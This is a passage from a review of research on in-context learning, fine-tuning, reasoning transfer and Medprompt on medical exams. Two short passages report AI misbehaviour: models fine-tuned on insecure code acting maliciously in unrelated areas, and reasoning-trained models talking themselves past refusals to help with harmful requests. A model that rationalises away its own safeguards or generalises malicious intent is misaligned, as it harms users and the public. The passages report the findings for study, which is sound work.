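Take the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". Suppose the model initially assigns a 10% chance to the task being nationality and 90% to occupation, and each example is four times as probable under nationality. The two examples multiply the odds of nationality by 16, from 1:9 to 16:9, which raises its probability to 64%. A third would raise it to 88%. "Polish" then becomes likely because the model has already learned Curie's nationality.

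Prompts like this differ from ordinary documents, which rarely jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the method still works if each example provides more evidence about the task than the odd format takes away. The proof assumes that the task is among the concepts in pre-training, so it doesn't cover learning a wholly new task.

The best-known evidence for this account comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They put 16 examples in the prompt and replaced the correct answers with random ones. Across 26 datasets and six models, each used in two ways, performance fell by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. It fell further, by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups, when they replaced the example questions with unrelated text. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points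 when the models predicted answers directly. The models seem to have used the examples to identify the kind of text and answers involved, and relied on pre-training to connect the two.

These tests used familiar tasks, such as judging sentiment, where a model can do well without learning anything from the answers in the prompt. The answers still mattered sometimes, as Min and colleagues found when GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification after every answer was made wrong.

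Ghosh and colleagues summarise two later studies, both from 2023. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models are better at following deliberately swapped labels, which requires them to override what they learned before. Jane Pan and colleagues proposed that in-context learning includes both recognising known tasks and learning new ones.

There is also a technical objection to calling the process Bayesian. If a Bayesian learner adds new examples drawn from its own predictions to its data, its forecast shouldn't drift in any direction on average. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from the same year that language models don't meet this requirement.

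The results on invented grammars are harder to explain as pure recognition, because no model had seen the grammars before and several still learned a good deal from 32 strings. The models may have recognised a more general task, such as continuing a list whose items share recurring pieces, but a "concept" this general is close to a method of learning. The effect of rare tokens still fits Xie and colleagues' view that in-context learning depends heavily on pre-training.

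### Gradient descent in a single pass

A second account treats in-context learning as a temporary form of training. Gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, changes weights in small steps that reduce the error on the examples. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that one attention layer can make the same prediction as a model trained for one such step, without changing its weights.

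They consider a simple model that predicts y = Wx and has N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives

W = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ.

The prediction for a new input x is therefore

Wx = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

The second formula also describes a simplified attention layer, which compares the new input with each example and adds up the examples' answers, weighted by similarity.

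Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and η is 0.4. Gradient descent gives W = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2 and predicts 6. Attention gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6. Both methods double the input, but only gradient descent stores that rule as a weight.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained small attention-only networks on many problems of this kind, the networks either arrived at this solution or made very similar predictions. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method on these problems that also accounts for how the slope of the error changes. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, since their main construction leaves out softmax,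 a standard component of attention.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this is weak evidence about real language models. The small networks were trained only on lists of examples, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. The construction would also need more than 99.99% of the weights in some of LLaMA's attention matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros.

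Their other main objection is that the order of examples matters in a prompt but not in gradient descent on a whole batch. When Shen and colleagues shuffled eight examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt, its output probabilities changed. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent but not an approximate one. The effect also shrinks in long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling 10.

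The grammar experiment provides further evidence that the two methods do not closely match. Ghosh and colleagues compared which test strings were easy or hard for each method. The results agreed to some extent, but agreement tended to fall as both methods learned the grammar better.

To sort text into categories, a model may mostly look up relevant examples in the prompt, which is simpler than combining them all into a general rule. Bertsch and colleagues found evidence for this when they prevented distant examples from influencing one another but still let the model use all of them to answer the test question. Accuracy stayed nearly the same. Lookup can't work quite the same way with the grammars, because no example contains the whole answer, though the model could still look up familiar pieces.

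### Turning the examples into temporary weights

Test-time training makes the comparison with gradient descent literal. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, start with the few examples that come with a new task and proceed as follows:

1. They leave out one example and put the others in a prompt, with the omitted one as the question. Repeating this for each example, in different orders, gives a small training set.
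2. For visual puzzles, they enlarge this set by rotating or flipping the grids and swapping colours.
3. They train a small set of added LoRA weights on these prompts, usually a separate set for each task.
4. They put all the original examples back in the prompt and ask the real question, using the temporary weights.

One test of test-time training used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which two to seven pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. The method raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to about six times its earlier level, even though the model had already been fine-tuned on other puzzles of this type. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on the public validation set.

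When Akyürek and colleagues trained on each example alone, without other examples in the prompt, the model solved 38% fewer puzzles. Leaving out the rotations and other transformations reduced the number solved by 55%. The method therefore depends on making many practice questions from a few examples, which is easier for grids than for most text.

The gain was smaller on text tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning tasks, putting ten examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 40.9% to 50.5%, and training on the same ten raised it to 57.8%. Some of the largest gains were on tasks with strict structural rules, such as completing sequences of brackets. This fits the grammar results, in which a model learned more from training on examples than from seeing the same examples in its prompt.

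### Training a model to use its examples

A longer-lasting way to combine fine-tuning with few-shot prompting is to train the model on prompts that contain examples and keep the new weights. Anil and colleagues did this for their coin puzzles. It can be useful when people keep adding solved cases after training ends, because they can put the new cases in the prompt instead of training the model again. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens the model's ability to use examples in its prompt.

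How well this works depends on which examples accompany each training question. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of choosing the examples. They tested four open models on translation, database queries and converting sentences into formal commands.

| Examples during training | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Random | learns the task, but gains little from a closely related example |
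| The most similar available | uses related examples, but is often weaker without them and more prone to copying |
| A mixture | does well or competitively in both situations |

Fine-tuning a model on prompts with random examples does little to teach it to use them, because they seldom help with the question. In translation, a model trained this way did worse than one fine-tuned without examples when a very similar sentence was available. If the examples are all similar to the question, the model can use their answers and learns less of the task itself.

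Malu and colleagues use a mixture that includes prompts of each type and others in which one similar example appears among random ones. These mixed prompts teach the model to find the relevant example and ignore the rest. They also add close paraphrases of the question, with the right answer, so that the model sees very similar cases even when the training set is small.

Examples in the prompt can still help after fine-tuning. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) found this when translating English into ten languages that have little training data. Fifty examples selected because they shared words with the text being translated worked about as well as 250 unselected ones.

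### Paying for every question or paying once

Prompting and fine-tuning can require different amounts of compute even with equal data. A prompted model processes the examples again for each question, while a fine-tuned model processes them many times during training but not when answering questions.

Liu and colleagues estimate that a standard language model with N weights needs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token it reads and 6N for each token it trains on. Their typical task had 41 examples of 98 tokens each, and a question that, together with all its possible answers, took 103 tokens. They trained for 1,000 steps on eight examples at a time, or 824,000 tokens in total.

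| Cost | Few-shot prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first question | none | 6N × 824,000 = 4,944,000N |
| For each question | 2N × (41 × 98 + 103) = 8,242N | 2N × 103 = 206N |

Fine-tuning saves 8,036N operations per question, so after 4,944,000 / 8,036, or about 615, questions it has saved as many operations as the training used. N cancels out, so the break-even point is the same for small and large models.

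Training on a token takes three times as much compute as only reading it. Fine-tuning with E passes over the examples therefore takes about as much compute as including those examples in the prompt for 3E questions. Liu and colleagues' schedule makes roughly 200 passes, so it would break even after about 600 questions. The grammar experiment's maximum of 50 passes would break even after 150, however many strings the training set contained.

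Liu and colleagues report a much larger advantage for fine-tuning, with their fine-tuned T0 using over 1,000 times less computation per question than GPT-3. GPT-3's prompt was 40 times as long, the model was 16 times as large, and T0's design halves the computation per token. Only the factor of 40 comes from the choice between prompting and fine-tuning.

Caching can remove most of that factor too. If every prompt begins with the same examples, the software can store the model's internal results for them and process only the new question. By the estimate above, each question then takes about 206N in computation with either method, so fine-tuning never saves enough to make up for the computation used in training. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to attend to the stored examples, which becomes large in long prompts. Storage can also be a problem. Liu and colleagues calculate that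 the stored results for 32 examples of 512 tokens each would take up more than 144 gigabytes for GPT-3.

A cache also rules out choosing different examples for each question, but this matters less in long prompts. On the bank messages, Bertsch and colleagues found that choosing examples similar to the question raised accuracy by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example and by 4.9 points when it held 1,500.

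Test-time training uses the most compute per question because it trains the model again for each new task. An ARC puzzle has only one to three test questions, so each round of training helps answer at most three.

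## Causal questions and transfer to untrained question types

A model can learn an invented grammar perfectly without improving at anything else. So to show that a method improves reasoning in general, researchers need to test the model on types of questions that were in neither the training data nor the prompt. Hüyük and colleagues built such a test from questions about cause and effect. They assumed that a model can often answer questions about what happened by recalling familiar patterns, but has to reason to work out what would have happened if something had been different.

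### Two questions about a candy party

In their main puzzle, a host gives each guest between 1 and 12 candies. Anna is happy with at least 4 candies and Bill with at least 6. Dave is happy if he gets at least 10 or if Anna and Bill are both happy.

Suppose Anna gets 2 candies, Bill gets 7 and Dave gets 3. The factual question is whether Dave is happy, and the answer is no. The counterfactual question is whether Dave would be happy if Anna were happy however many candies she got. Anna and Bill would then both be happy, so Dave would be too.

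Together, the two answers show that Anna's happiness would have been sufficient for Dave's. A model that answers yes both times gets the counterfactual question right, but its answers imply that Anna's mood made no difference. Likewise, if Anna and Dave are both happy, her happiness was necessary for his only if he would have been unhappy without it.

High accuracy on factual questions can hide a poor grasp of causes. Even separate scores for factual and causal questions don't show how often a model gets both right for the same situation. If a model gets 20% of each kind wrong, it gets both right in 80% of situations when the errors fall on the same situations, but in only 60% when they never coincide.

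Hüyük and colleagues' combined measures score each situation as a whole. For necessity, the model's two answers imply one of three verdicts: the cause was necessary, it was not, or the question doesn't arise because the cause or the effect was absent. If N is the true verdict and N̂ the one implied by the model's answers, the necessity inconsistency rate is

N-IR = P(N̂ ≠ N).

They define a similar rate for sufficiency and two more for situations where only the cause or only the effect is present, then average all four. An earlier approach compared how often causes were necessary overall, so errors could cancel out. If a cause is necessary in half of the relevant situations, a model that gets every verdict backwards still produces the correct overall rate of 50%.

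### Training on pairs of answers

Hüyük and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3 mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, using what they call counterfactual feedback. They tried three versions:

- In the supervised version, a second model writes out the correct yes-or-no answer to each factual and counterfactual question, and Phi-3 learns to imitate it.
- In the preference version, Phi-3 answers each question ten times, and training makes its correct answers more likely relative to its incorrect ones.
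- Causal consistency feedback puts both questions in one dialogue and prefers pairs of answers that give more of the four causal verdicts correctly.

The first test used the relation the models had been trained on, Anna's effect on Dave, with new numbers of candies. Training on only factual or only counterfactual questions reduced errors on that type of question but did not make the sufficiency verdicts more accurate. Causal consistency feedback substantially reduced both kinds of error and the inconsistency.

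### Which causal relations carried over

In the harder test, the model was trained on some causal relations and tested on others. The table gives the average inconsistency rate on three more realistic problems: choosing a breast cancer treatment, identifying a fault on a power line, and working out how long a download takes. The untrained model scores 1, and lower is better. An arrow means "affects".

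| Trained on | Tested on | Supervised | Preference | Causal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | A → B | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| A → B | A → another effect | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| A → B | another cause → B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| A → B and B → C | A → C | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| A → B and A → C | B → C | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| A → C and B → C | A → B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Joining two trained links into a chain roughly halved the inconsistency. It was also the most successful kind of transfer in the candy puzzle.

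When the questions kept the cause but changed the effect, every model did worse than it had before training. With causal consistency feedback, the average error rate doubled. One possible reason is that the effects in the medical problem are surgery and therapy, and the conditions that call for one often rule out the other, so a model that carried over its trained answers would often be wrong.

When the cause changes between training and testing but the effect does not, the factual question also stays the same because it is about the effect. This explains part of the apparent success. In the candy puzzle, this kind of training improved verdicts on necessity, which depended mostly on the factual answers, but not verdicts on sufficiency. Hüyük and colleagues attribute the improvement to better recall.

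The evidence on working backwards to a single link is mixed. The last row of the table comes from the download problem alone. In the candy puzzle, inferring B → C was harder when A also affected C directly, because examples of A's total effect can't show how much of it passes through B. No method clearly improved on the untrained model in that case.

Training on counterfactual questions may also help less than the table suggests. In the main comparison, models trained only on factual questions were given half as many answers. When Hüyük and colleagues doubled the factual examples, preference training on those alone scored 0.40 and 0.73 on the last two rows, better than any method in the table.

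### The same test for worked examples

Hüyük and colleagues apply the same standard to worked examples in a prompt as to fine-tuning. To show that the examples elicited reasoning, an experimenter would need to find better answers not only to similar questions but also to new problems that require the same concepts in a new chain. In the candy party example, the experimenter could explain in the prompt how Anna affects Bill and how Bill affects Cory, then ask how Anna affects Cory.

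They did not run this experiment. They also told the models to be as concise as possible, so their results don't show how much written reasoning would have helped without any training.

### A card game with a new rule

Changing the rules of a familiar task is another way to separate a general method from a memorised one. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses such changes to compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). In its card game, the model must make 24 from four cards, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. With a king, 2, 3 and 4, the training rule allows 10 × 3 − 2 − 4, while the test rule requires a different solution, such as 13 + 2 × 4 + 3.

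The second task was navigating city streets from written directions. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and an image version. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules, which is the share of hands solved for cards and the share of individual steps that were correct for navigation.

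| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and used equal computation. Their results differed in a similar way when the cards' appearance changed instead of the rules. Training on black cards with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 13.7%.

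The title overstates how separate the methods were, because the starting model had already received some supervised fine-tuning. Without it, every attempt at reinforcement learning on the text card game failed, since the model's answers rambled and the scoring program found nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore performance under the new rule after too much supervised fine-tuning. The gains from reinforcement learning on the card game were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback. Accuracy under the new rule rose by about 0.5 points with one round of checking and by 6 with ten.

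### Varied rules and written reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, investigated why supervised fine-tuning failed. They gave a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B prompts that stated a new value for the face cards, but scored its answers by the old value. It succeeded 68% of the time, close to its 71% on ordinary hands, so it could still play the game but was ignoring the stated rule. Every training prompt had stated the same rule, so the model could learn to answer correctly without using it.

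Lin and colleagues then varied the value of the face cards during training, added written reasoning to the training answers, or did both. These are the resulting success rates for the Llama model.

| Training | Face cards = 10 | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Written reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
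| Written reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Varying the rules during training was enough for the model to handle face cards worth 5, but not Chu and colleagues' test, which introduces numbers above 10. Written reasoning made the larger difference on that test. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the model needed both varied training and written reasoning. When arbitrary symbols replaced the movement commands, a Qwen model trained on written reasoning alone succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 100% when its training also varied the commands.

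These results show that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to follow new rules, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned models may have learned a general solution that reinforcement learning had already produced. Lin and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report by its average score across the tests, including those with changed rules, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

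### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a larger change than a new rule for a card game. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they examined whether training only on mathematics improves a model in other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct solutions with written reasoning from the larger Qwen3-32B. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward for correct final answers.

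| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
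| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The two methods performed similarly in mathematics and science but very differently on tests that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 published reasoning models of different sizes and families. They connect this pattern to how far each method moves the model from its starting point.

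Some of the losses probably come more from the form of the answers than from lost ability. HaluEval questions take a yes or no answer, so a model that guessed would get about half right. The fine-tuned model scored 2.3%, which suggests that it mostly failed to give answers the scoring program could read. That is a problem for users, but it is much easier to fix than lost knowledge.

Huan and colleagues also summarise transfer in an index that divides the relative gain in other subjects by the relative gain in mathematics. The index can mislead because dividing by a small gain in mathematics inflates it. They fine-tuned one model on solutions without long reasoning, and its average mathematics score rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%. Yet its index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for reinforcement learning.

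### Longer training and more solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer when they trained the same base model for one pass on 20,480 mathematics solutions. Over eight passes, scores in several other subjects fell, then rose above their starting level. Programming improved from 37.5% to 55.1%, GPQA from 44.1% to 63.3% and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. A single pass with the same number of updates, in smaller batches, gave 45.4%, 46.8% and 59.8%. Researchers who stop training early can therefore mistake unfinished training for a limit of the method.

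The kind of solution used in training also mattered. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the programming score to 20.4%. The model improved in several subjects after training on long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, while training on mathematics problems without the long reasoning raised it only to 17.0%. Countdown involves almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, so Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned habits such as checking its work and going back when an approach fails.

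This transfer depended on the base model. The smallest model trained on the mathematics solutions, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved little or got worse, even in mathematics. It wrote long answers but seems to have copied only the style of the reasoning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, also object that reinforcement learning usually gets more data, because it samples several solutions to each problem while supervised fine-tuning often gets one. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics used eight solutions per problem and raised the average score on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem produced a lower average.

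Supervised fine-tuning nearly caught up with reinforcement learning when its data was increased to about 39,000 correct solutions, the same number that reinforcement learning had used. With about 138,000 solutions, including 98,000 with wrong final answers, it matched reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a mix of 90% solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B gave better results than reinforcement learning.

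Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, which the models then used more often in other subjects. But as in Lin and colleagues' study, most of the best training data came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Format also affects the averages. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, one fine-tuned model scored 1.1%, while guessing would give about 10% because most questions have ten options.

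Together, the replies show that supervised fine-tuning can transfer to other subjects if the base model is capable and the training data includes enough good written reasoning. Whether reinforcement learning adds new ability is a separate question.

### Changes nobody trained for

The effects of narrow training can also spread further than its designers want. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in areas unrelated to programming. One hypothesis is that the models picked up the malicious intent implied by the code and applied it elsewhere. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) lists later examples of the same effect, including a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then acted as if it were living in that century.

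Terry tested whether training a model on something as harmless as favourite sports teams could change its politics. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 98 answers naming teams from coastal American states and another on 99 answers naming teams from the South. Terry predicted that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative, then asked both to rate their support for nine political positions or institutions from 0 to 9.

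The answers changed, but not as predicted. When asked to rate support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, both models often answered 0, while the original model answered 5. Both also gave answers more supportive of gun rights and of abortion, so neither moved clearly to the left or right. On most questions, the two models' answers were closer to each other than to the original model's.

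This makes it unlikely that the models had absorbed regional politics from the names of the teams. Terry suggests that the training may have taught them to express opinions, which the original model usually declines to do. Some of their explanations contradicted the rating or made no sense, so the training may also have damaged the models. A third copy trained to name favourite colours could help distinguish these possibilities from an effect of sport. The study used nine questions and one base model, so it is better evidence that answers can shift than of how far they usually shift.

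Ren and colleagues found a more consistent side effect, which was that models trained on long mathematical reasoning complied with harmful requests much more often than before. The models would begin with a warning, then justify helping, for example by saying that the answer was "for educational purposes". A rule-based detector found such justifications in 6.3% of responses before training and 67.3% afterwards. After training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning, the figure was 31.0%. Ren and colleagues suspect that the persistence that helps with hard problems also leads the model to treat its own refusal as an obstacle.

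### What to hold out

A study has to hold out whole types of question before it can claim a general improvement. The type to hold out depends on the claim. It is a causal relation for the candy party, a rule for the card game, and a subject other than mathematics for training in mathematics. Testing only on new numbers or longer instances of one puzzle supports a narrower claim.

The held-out question type also has to stay out of everything that shapes the result, including prompt examples, the training data for any model that writes the solutions, and the choice of which version to report. Varied training can make a new type familiar. If a model was trained on face cards worth 8, 9 and 10, a value of 5 is closer to another instance of the same type than to a new type. A stricter test would change something that never varied in training, such as the target of 24.

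Each question type needs its own score. Across the six rows of Hüyük and colleagues' table, causal consistency feedback averages 0.77, which looks like a moderate improvement, but in one row inconsistency rose by 80%. Counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones would also show whether a model had lost an ability or had only stopped using the expected format.

The tests should include behaviour that the training wasn't meant to change, such as refusing harmful requests. Almost any fine-tuning might shift this behaviour, so the fine-tuned model should be compared with both the base model and a second model given the same amount of training on unrelated material. The second comparison would show how much of the change comes from the content of the training material.

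## Medical exams with a prompted general model and a tuned specialist

The best-known result on medical exams comes from *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 outscored a fine-tuned medical model through prompting alone, using a procedure called Medprompt. The fine-tuned model might have been expected to do better, because professional exams test specialist knowledge as well as reasoning.

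The medical model was Google's Med-PaLM 2. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team fine-tuned the general model PaLM 2 on 193,000 exam questions and 64 longer answers to health questions asked by the public. The main comparison used MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

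### How Medprompt works

Medprompt starts from a set of training questions with known answers. It runs the first two steps once and the others for every new question.

1. An embedding model turns each training question into a vector, a list of numbers that puts questions with similar meanings close together.
2. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for each training question. The software keeps the question only if the answer is right.
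3. The software computes a vector for the new question and retrieves the five nearest training questions. The distance between vectors u and v is 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).
4. GPT-4 gets these five questions with their reasoning and answers, followed by the new question. It answers five times, with the options in a new random order each time.
5. The most common of the five answers becomes the final one.

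Medprompt therefore also uses the exams' training questions, but it looks up relevant ones for each new question instead of training the model on them. The check in step 2 removes reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but not faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

Majority voting helps on questions that a model usually gets right. Suppose each attempt has an independent 70% chance of being right, and all wrong attempts pick the same option. At least three attempts out of five are then right with probability

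10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%.

If each attempt has only a 40% chance, the vote lowers accuracy to 32%.

A vote over several chains of thought can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Some models pick the option in a particular position, such as the first, more often than they should, which adds votes to the same wrong answer. Shuffling the options between chains spreads those votes across different answers. Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla (2024), in *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval*, measured the effect on an 8-billion-parameter medical model, with no examples in the prompt. The model scored 64.3% on MedQA with one chain of thought, 64.1% with a vote over 20 chains, and 67.6% with the vote and shuffled options.

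### Scores and their breakdown

The table shows results on MedQA, on questions from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and on questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA).

| Exam | GPT-4, five plain examples | Med-PaLM 2, best result | GPT-4, Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81.4% | 86.5% | 90.2% |
| MedMCQA | 72.4% | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 75.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |

On MedQA, Medprompt made 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. It used five answers per question, while Med-PaLM 2's most elaborate prompting method used 44. Medprompt's score rose slightly, to 90.6%, with 20 examples and 11 answers per question.

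Nori and colleagues added the parts of Medprompt one at a time to measure each part's contribution on MedQA. Chain of thought added 3.4 points, while few-shot examples and shuffled voting added 2.2 each. They warn that these gains depend on the order of addition, because the parts affect one another. Averaging each part's contribution over every possible order would be fairer, but that requires testing every combination of parts.

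With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 also scored higher when the examples used its own reasoning (86.9%) than when they used reasoning that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%). One example concerns a runner with rib pain and asks which muscle would help. The expert immediately names the right muscle, while GPT-4 first names the muscle mainly responsible for the movement, notes that it isn't among the options, and then explains why one of the listed muscles could help.

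GPT-4 may work better with examples of its own reasoning, as Nori and colleagues suggest. But that reasoning was also longer and more detailed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of who wrote the examples from that of their length.

### Two checks on generalisation

Anyone who tries many prompts on the same questions may end up with one that works only on those questions. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each exam's questions until they had finished designing Medprompt. Average accuracy was 91.3% on the reserved questions and 90.6% on those used during development. This is good evidence against overfitting, but both sets came from the same exams, so the test doesn't show how well Medprompt works on other kinds of questions.

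The researchers also tried Medprompt on eight exams outside the original set. Two were for nurses, and the others covered electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology. The average gain over a prompt without examples was 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 on the medical exams. The procedure therefore works in other subjects, though this is different from a model applying a skill it learned in medicine to law.

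All of these exams are multiple choice, which makes it easy to shuffle the options and count votes. For free-text answers, Nori and colleagues suggest choosing the answer most similar to the others, but they didn't test this. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues rewrote MedQA as open-ended questions and found that models were significantly less accurate without the options.

Singhal and colleagues tested Med-PaLM 2 on longer answers. For 1,066 health questions from the public, physicians compared its answers with those of other physicians and preferred Med-PaLM 2's on eight of nine criteria. Nori and colleagues didn't test Medprompt this way, so its lead on exams doesn't show that it would write better answers for patients.

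### Different base models

The comparison can't show whether prompting is better than fine-tuning, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different models. A fair test would need scores for each model with and without fine-tuning, and with and without Medprompt.

GPT-4 may have been the stronger model. Singhal and colleagues cite a MedQA score of 86.1%, nearly equal to Med-PaLM 2's best, for an unreleased version of GPT-4 prompted with only five plain examples. The released GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further for general use, scored 81.4% with the same kind of prompt. Some of Medprompt's gain may therefore have made up for performance lost in that training.

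Med-PaLM 2 also relied on prompting, so the comparison was between prompting alone and fine-tuning combined with prompting. The main version of Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% with five plain examples and 85.4% with a method that samples 11 chains of thought, puts them all in the prompt, samples 33 revised answers and takes a vote. The 86.5% came from a separate version fine-tuned only on MedQA.

Even the 8.8-point improvement within GPT-4 may come partly from a newer model. According to *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), the 81.4% came from the first release of GPT-4 and the 90.2% from the later GPT-4 Turbo.

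### The follow-up with o1-preview

The 2024 paper repeated the tests with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples. Adding five examples significantly lowered that score, and few-shot prompting also lowered its average score on the other exams. This fits the later evidence that examples do little to help a reasoning model that already works well.

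Voting still raised o1-preview's score on every exam, probably because it removes some of the model's random errors. Prompting the model to take its time also helped.

To check whether o1-preview had memorised old exams, Nori and colleagues tested it on 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, which was held after the model's training data ended. o1-preview scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

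Answering all of MedQA with GPT-4o cost about $5 using few-shot examples, with 88% accuracy, and about $50 using Medprompt, with 92%. Using o1-preview with five votes raised accuracy to 96% but cost about $500. Prompting a cheaper model was therefore still worthwhile in 2024 for users who could accept a few more errors.

### Medical models and their own base models

Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from isolates the effect of the medical training. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for ten language models, many of which had received further training on medical articles. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, from up to 110 combinations of format and examples.

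With three examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better than its general counterpart in 12.4% of comparisons on exam questions, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on an exam's training questions, the medical model led by an average of only 1.6 points.

The result depended on the choice of prompt. The medical model Clinical-Camel-70B beat its base model on 54.5% of the exams when both used the prompt chosen for the medical model, but on none when each model used its own best prompt. For one exam, the prompts differed mainly in their examples and in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

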